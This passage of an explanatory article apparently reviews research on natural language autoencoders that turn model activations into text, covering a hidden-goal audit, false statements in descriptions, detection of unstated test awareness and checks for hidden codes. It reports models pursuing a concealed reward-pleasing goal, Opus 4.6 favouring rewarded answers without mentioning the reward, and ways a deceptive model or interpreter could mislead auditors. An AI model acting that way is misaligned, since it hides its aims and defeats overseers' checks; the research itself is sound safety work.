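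They also gave the tool to an agent that audited the Claude model with a hidden goal of pleasing reward models. By reading the descriptions and chatting with the model, the agent could find the goal without seeing any training data, which Anthropic had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. An SAE trained on the same general text did not reliably help. The choice of layer mattered, since descriptions from a later layer covered individual habits but not the goal behind them.

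In the same experiment, agents that could search all of the model's training data did worse than those that could search only the earliest stage, which contained the made-up documents about reward models. The agents with full access mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they expected a fault to come from there.

All this takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 5,000-token reasoning text would produce 2.5 million tokens, which a person or another model would have to read.

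### Invented details and borrowed information

The descriptions often contain false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbaliser wrongly described it as referring to a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that statements were more likely to be true if they recurred at several nearby tokens. They therefore gave more weight to themes and recurring statements when reading the descriptions.

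Training did not reduce the rate of false statements, even though a false statement should make the activation harder to rebuild. On average, deleting true statements worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify the false statements in a single description.

These checks work only for statements about the text, which people can compare with the original. The statements that matter most for safety are about what the model is planning or suspects, and there is no original to compare those with. Some reading rules may apply to these statements too, but a consistent misinterpretation could recur at every token.

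A true statement can also mislead if the interpreter inferred it from the prompt alone. Activations contain a good deal of information about the prompt, so an interpreter can recover the prompt, read it as any language model would, and answer from that. Researchers call this text inversion, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes it as a reason why oracles are hard to evaluate. Suppose an interpreter detects a user's annoyance 82% of the time, and an ordinary language model that reads the conversation detects it 80% of the time. Then at most a small part of the interpreter's success is evidence that it reveals anything beyond what is in the conversation.

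The invented biographies avoid this problem because the prompt contains only a name. However, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier research in which interpreters often reported what they had learned in their own training instead of what the other model had learned. The paper also found that an interpreter could solve existing tests from the transcript alone.

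That complicates the result of the hidden-goal audit. Its verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the goal, so its parameters already contained traces of the made-up documents. It may have read the goal from the activations, or the activations may merely have prompted it to repeat what it had already learned. The difference may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the goal, but it matters a great deal to anyone who takes the description as evidence that the goal was influencing a particular answer.

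*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proposes tests based on information that should help a model predict text but that the model has probably not learned to state. In one test, the verbaliser has to use the model's activations to identify which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay speaks. If the languages were equally common, guessing would succeed about 11% of the time, but comparing the verbaliser with a language model that reads the essays would be more informative.

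### Whether a description reports a belief

Anthropic uses these descriptions to look for cases where a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write so. Nobody can observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied things that should affect the suspicion. They compared tests with real use, steered Opus 4.6 towards and away from recognising tests, and rewrote test prompts to seem more natural. In each case, the share of descriptions that mentioned tests rose or fell as expected. In 10 of 16 tests, more than 5% of the answers had at least one description that mentioned a test, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected one.

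*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that these experiments can't distinguish a belief about being tested from other things that change along with it. The activation might represent an artificial-sounding prompt or the usual format of a benchmark. Steering and rewriting would affect such a representation in the same way, and the verbaliser might describe it as a suspicion of being tested.

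The researchers included real requests that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempted jailbreaks. These resemble the safety tests in subject, but the descriptions seldom mentioned tests there, so harmful content alone doesn't explain the result. But real requests may lack the artificial wording of a test, and that wording could explain it instead. A better experiment would include real requests that look artificial and tests that don't, to see whether the descriptions mention tests because of the wording or because the request is actually a test.

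The rates are also hard to interpret. On the blackmail test, the model wrote about being tested more often than the descriptions mentioned it, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer. But even the descriptions of tokens next to a written suspicion didn't mention any suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare situations rather than to estimate how strongly a model believes something.

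### An interpreter that people cannot inspect

Researchers who doubt an attribution graph can examine a circuit, but with a verbaliser they have only its text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a statement, and that the text might include inferences that the activation doesn't contain. Karvonen and colleagues similarly give up an understanding of the mechanism in return for a tool that answers in plain language.

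A verbaliser's wording might also carry hidden information. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. If the verbaliser and reconstructor were using a private code, these changes should have ruined the reconstruction. They did little harm, and the damage didn't grow during training. But in early runs without the imitation stage, some verbalisers wrote garbled text while their reconstruction improved, and the final versions' writing also got worse as training went on. The researchers think enough training would probably produce a code.

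The imitation stage brings a different risk, because it teaches the verbaliser what an explanation should sound like. Claude's guesses came from reading the text, so the verbaliser starts out repeating one AI's guesses about what another might be thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* examines this by starting some verbalisers on deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe is about dogs. If a verbaliser could keep making such errors and still allow accurate reconstruction, accurate reconstruction would not guarantee that the descriptions are right.

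Li and colleagues found that an interpreter reads a target's activations better when it starts as a copy of the target, but a copy may also share the target's blind spots. A model with a planted trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, and its copy may do no better, even if a simple probe can detect it. A deceptive model that interprets itself may also misreport deliberately. Barez and colleagues list this among the ways self-explanation can fail, along with confident invention and answers that change when someone rephrases the question. Anthropic hopes that a verbaliser will be more honest than the model it describes, because its training rewards it for conveying the whole activation. This is plausible but remains a guess about how a deceptive model's copy would behave.

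### How to check the interpreter

An intervention can test what a description implies. For the couplet about the starving rabbit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes throughout the description. They passed the old and new versions to the reconstructor and added the difference between its outputs to Opus 4.6's activations. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" in roughly half the attempts, sometimes with odd wording. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the intervention may simply have promoted that word.

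A second experiment avoids this weakness. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the resulting difference vector. It then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. The edit did not specify which number to choose, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. The behaviour was fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

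Another test is whether a description helps people predict what the model will do on new inputs. If the description mentions a preference for even numbers, people who read it should be better at predicting what the model will do when the reward changes than people who have read only the prompt. This test would expose an interpreter that merely rephrases the transcript, whereas an intervention might not.

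Researchers can also test an interpreter by planting an answer for it to find, as in a blind audit. Barez and colleagues suggest building features designed to fool the interpreter, then training it on the ones that succeed. They would also generate each explanation several times, with different settings or different language models, and send inconsistent results to a person. Repeating the explanations this way catches random inventions but not errors that all the interpreters share.

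People can look for shared errors by checking a random sample of labels, and the survey gives 5% as an example. The reviewers should not know which explanations an automatic check has flagged or approved, because that might influence them. For a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, a 5% sample is about 1,640 labels, which is enough to estimate how often labels are wrong. But if only ten labels conceal something dangerous, the sample has a 60% chance of missing all ten. The survey therefore combines random sampling with extra attention to features that seem relevant to safety. A dangerous feature would escape that extra attention if the interpreter gave it an innocent label.

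The survey also proposes that an automated system state how confident it is and how often it has been wrong on cases with known answers, and that regulators treat the system's explanations as weak evidence until a person or an experiment has confirmed them. Regulators should repeat the analysis when the interpreter or the model changes. Barez and colleagues would not accept a model's account of itself as proof that it has no hidden objective, however well it had done on other tests.

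Developers may not have to train a new interpreter each time they repeat the analysis. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a natural language autoencoder rebuilds activations almost as accurately when applied to a lightly fine-tuned version of the same model. But a small amount of training can give a model a new secret, and an interpreter may rebuild almost all of an activation while leaving out the part that changed. Developers would still need to test the interpreter on the new version with questions whose answers they know.
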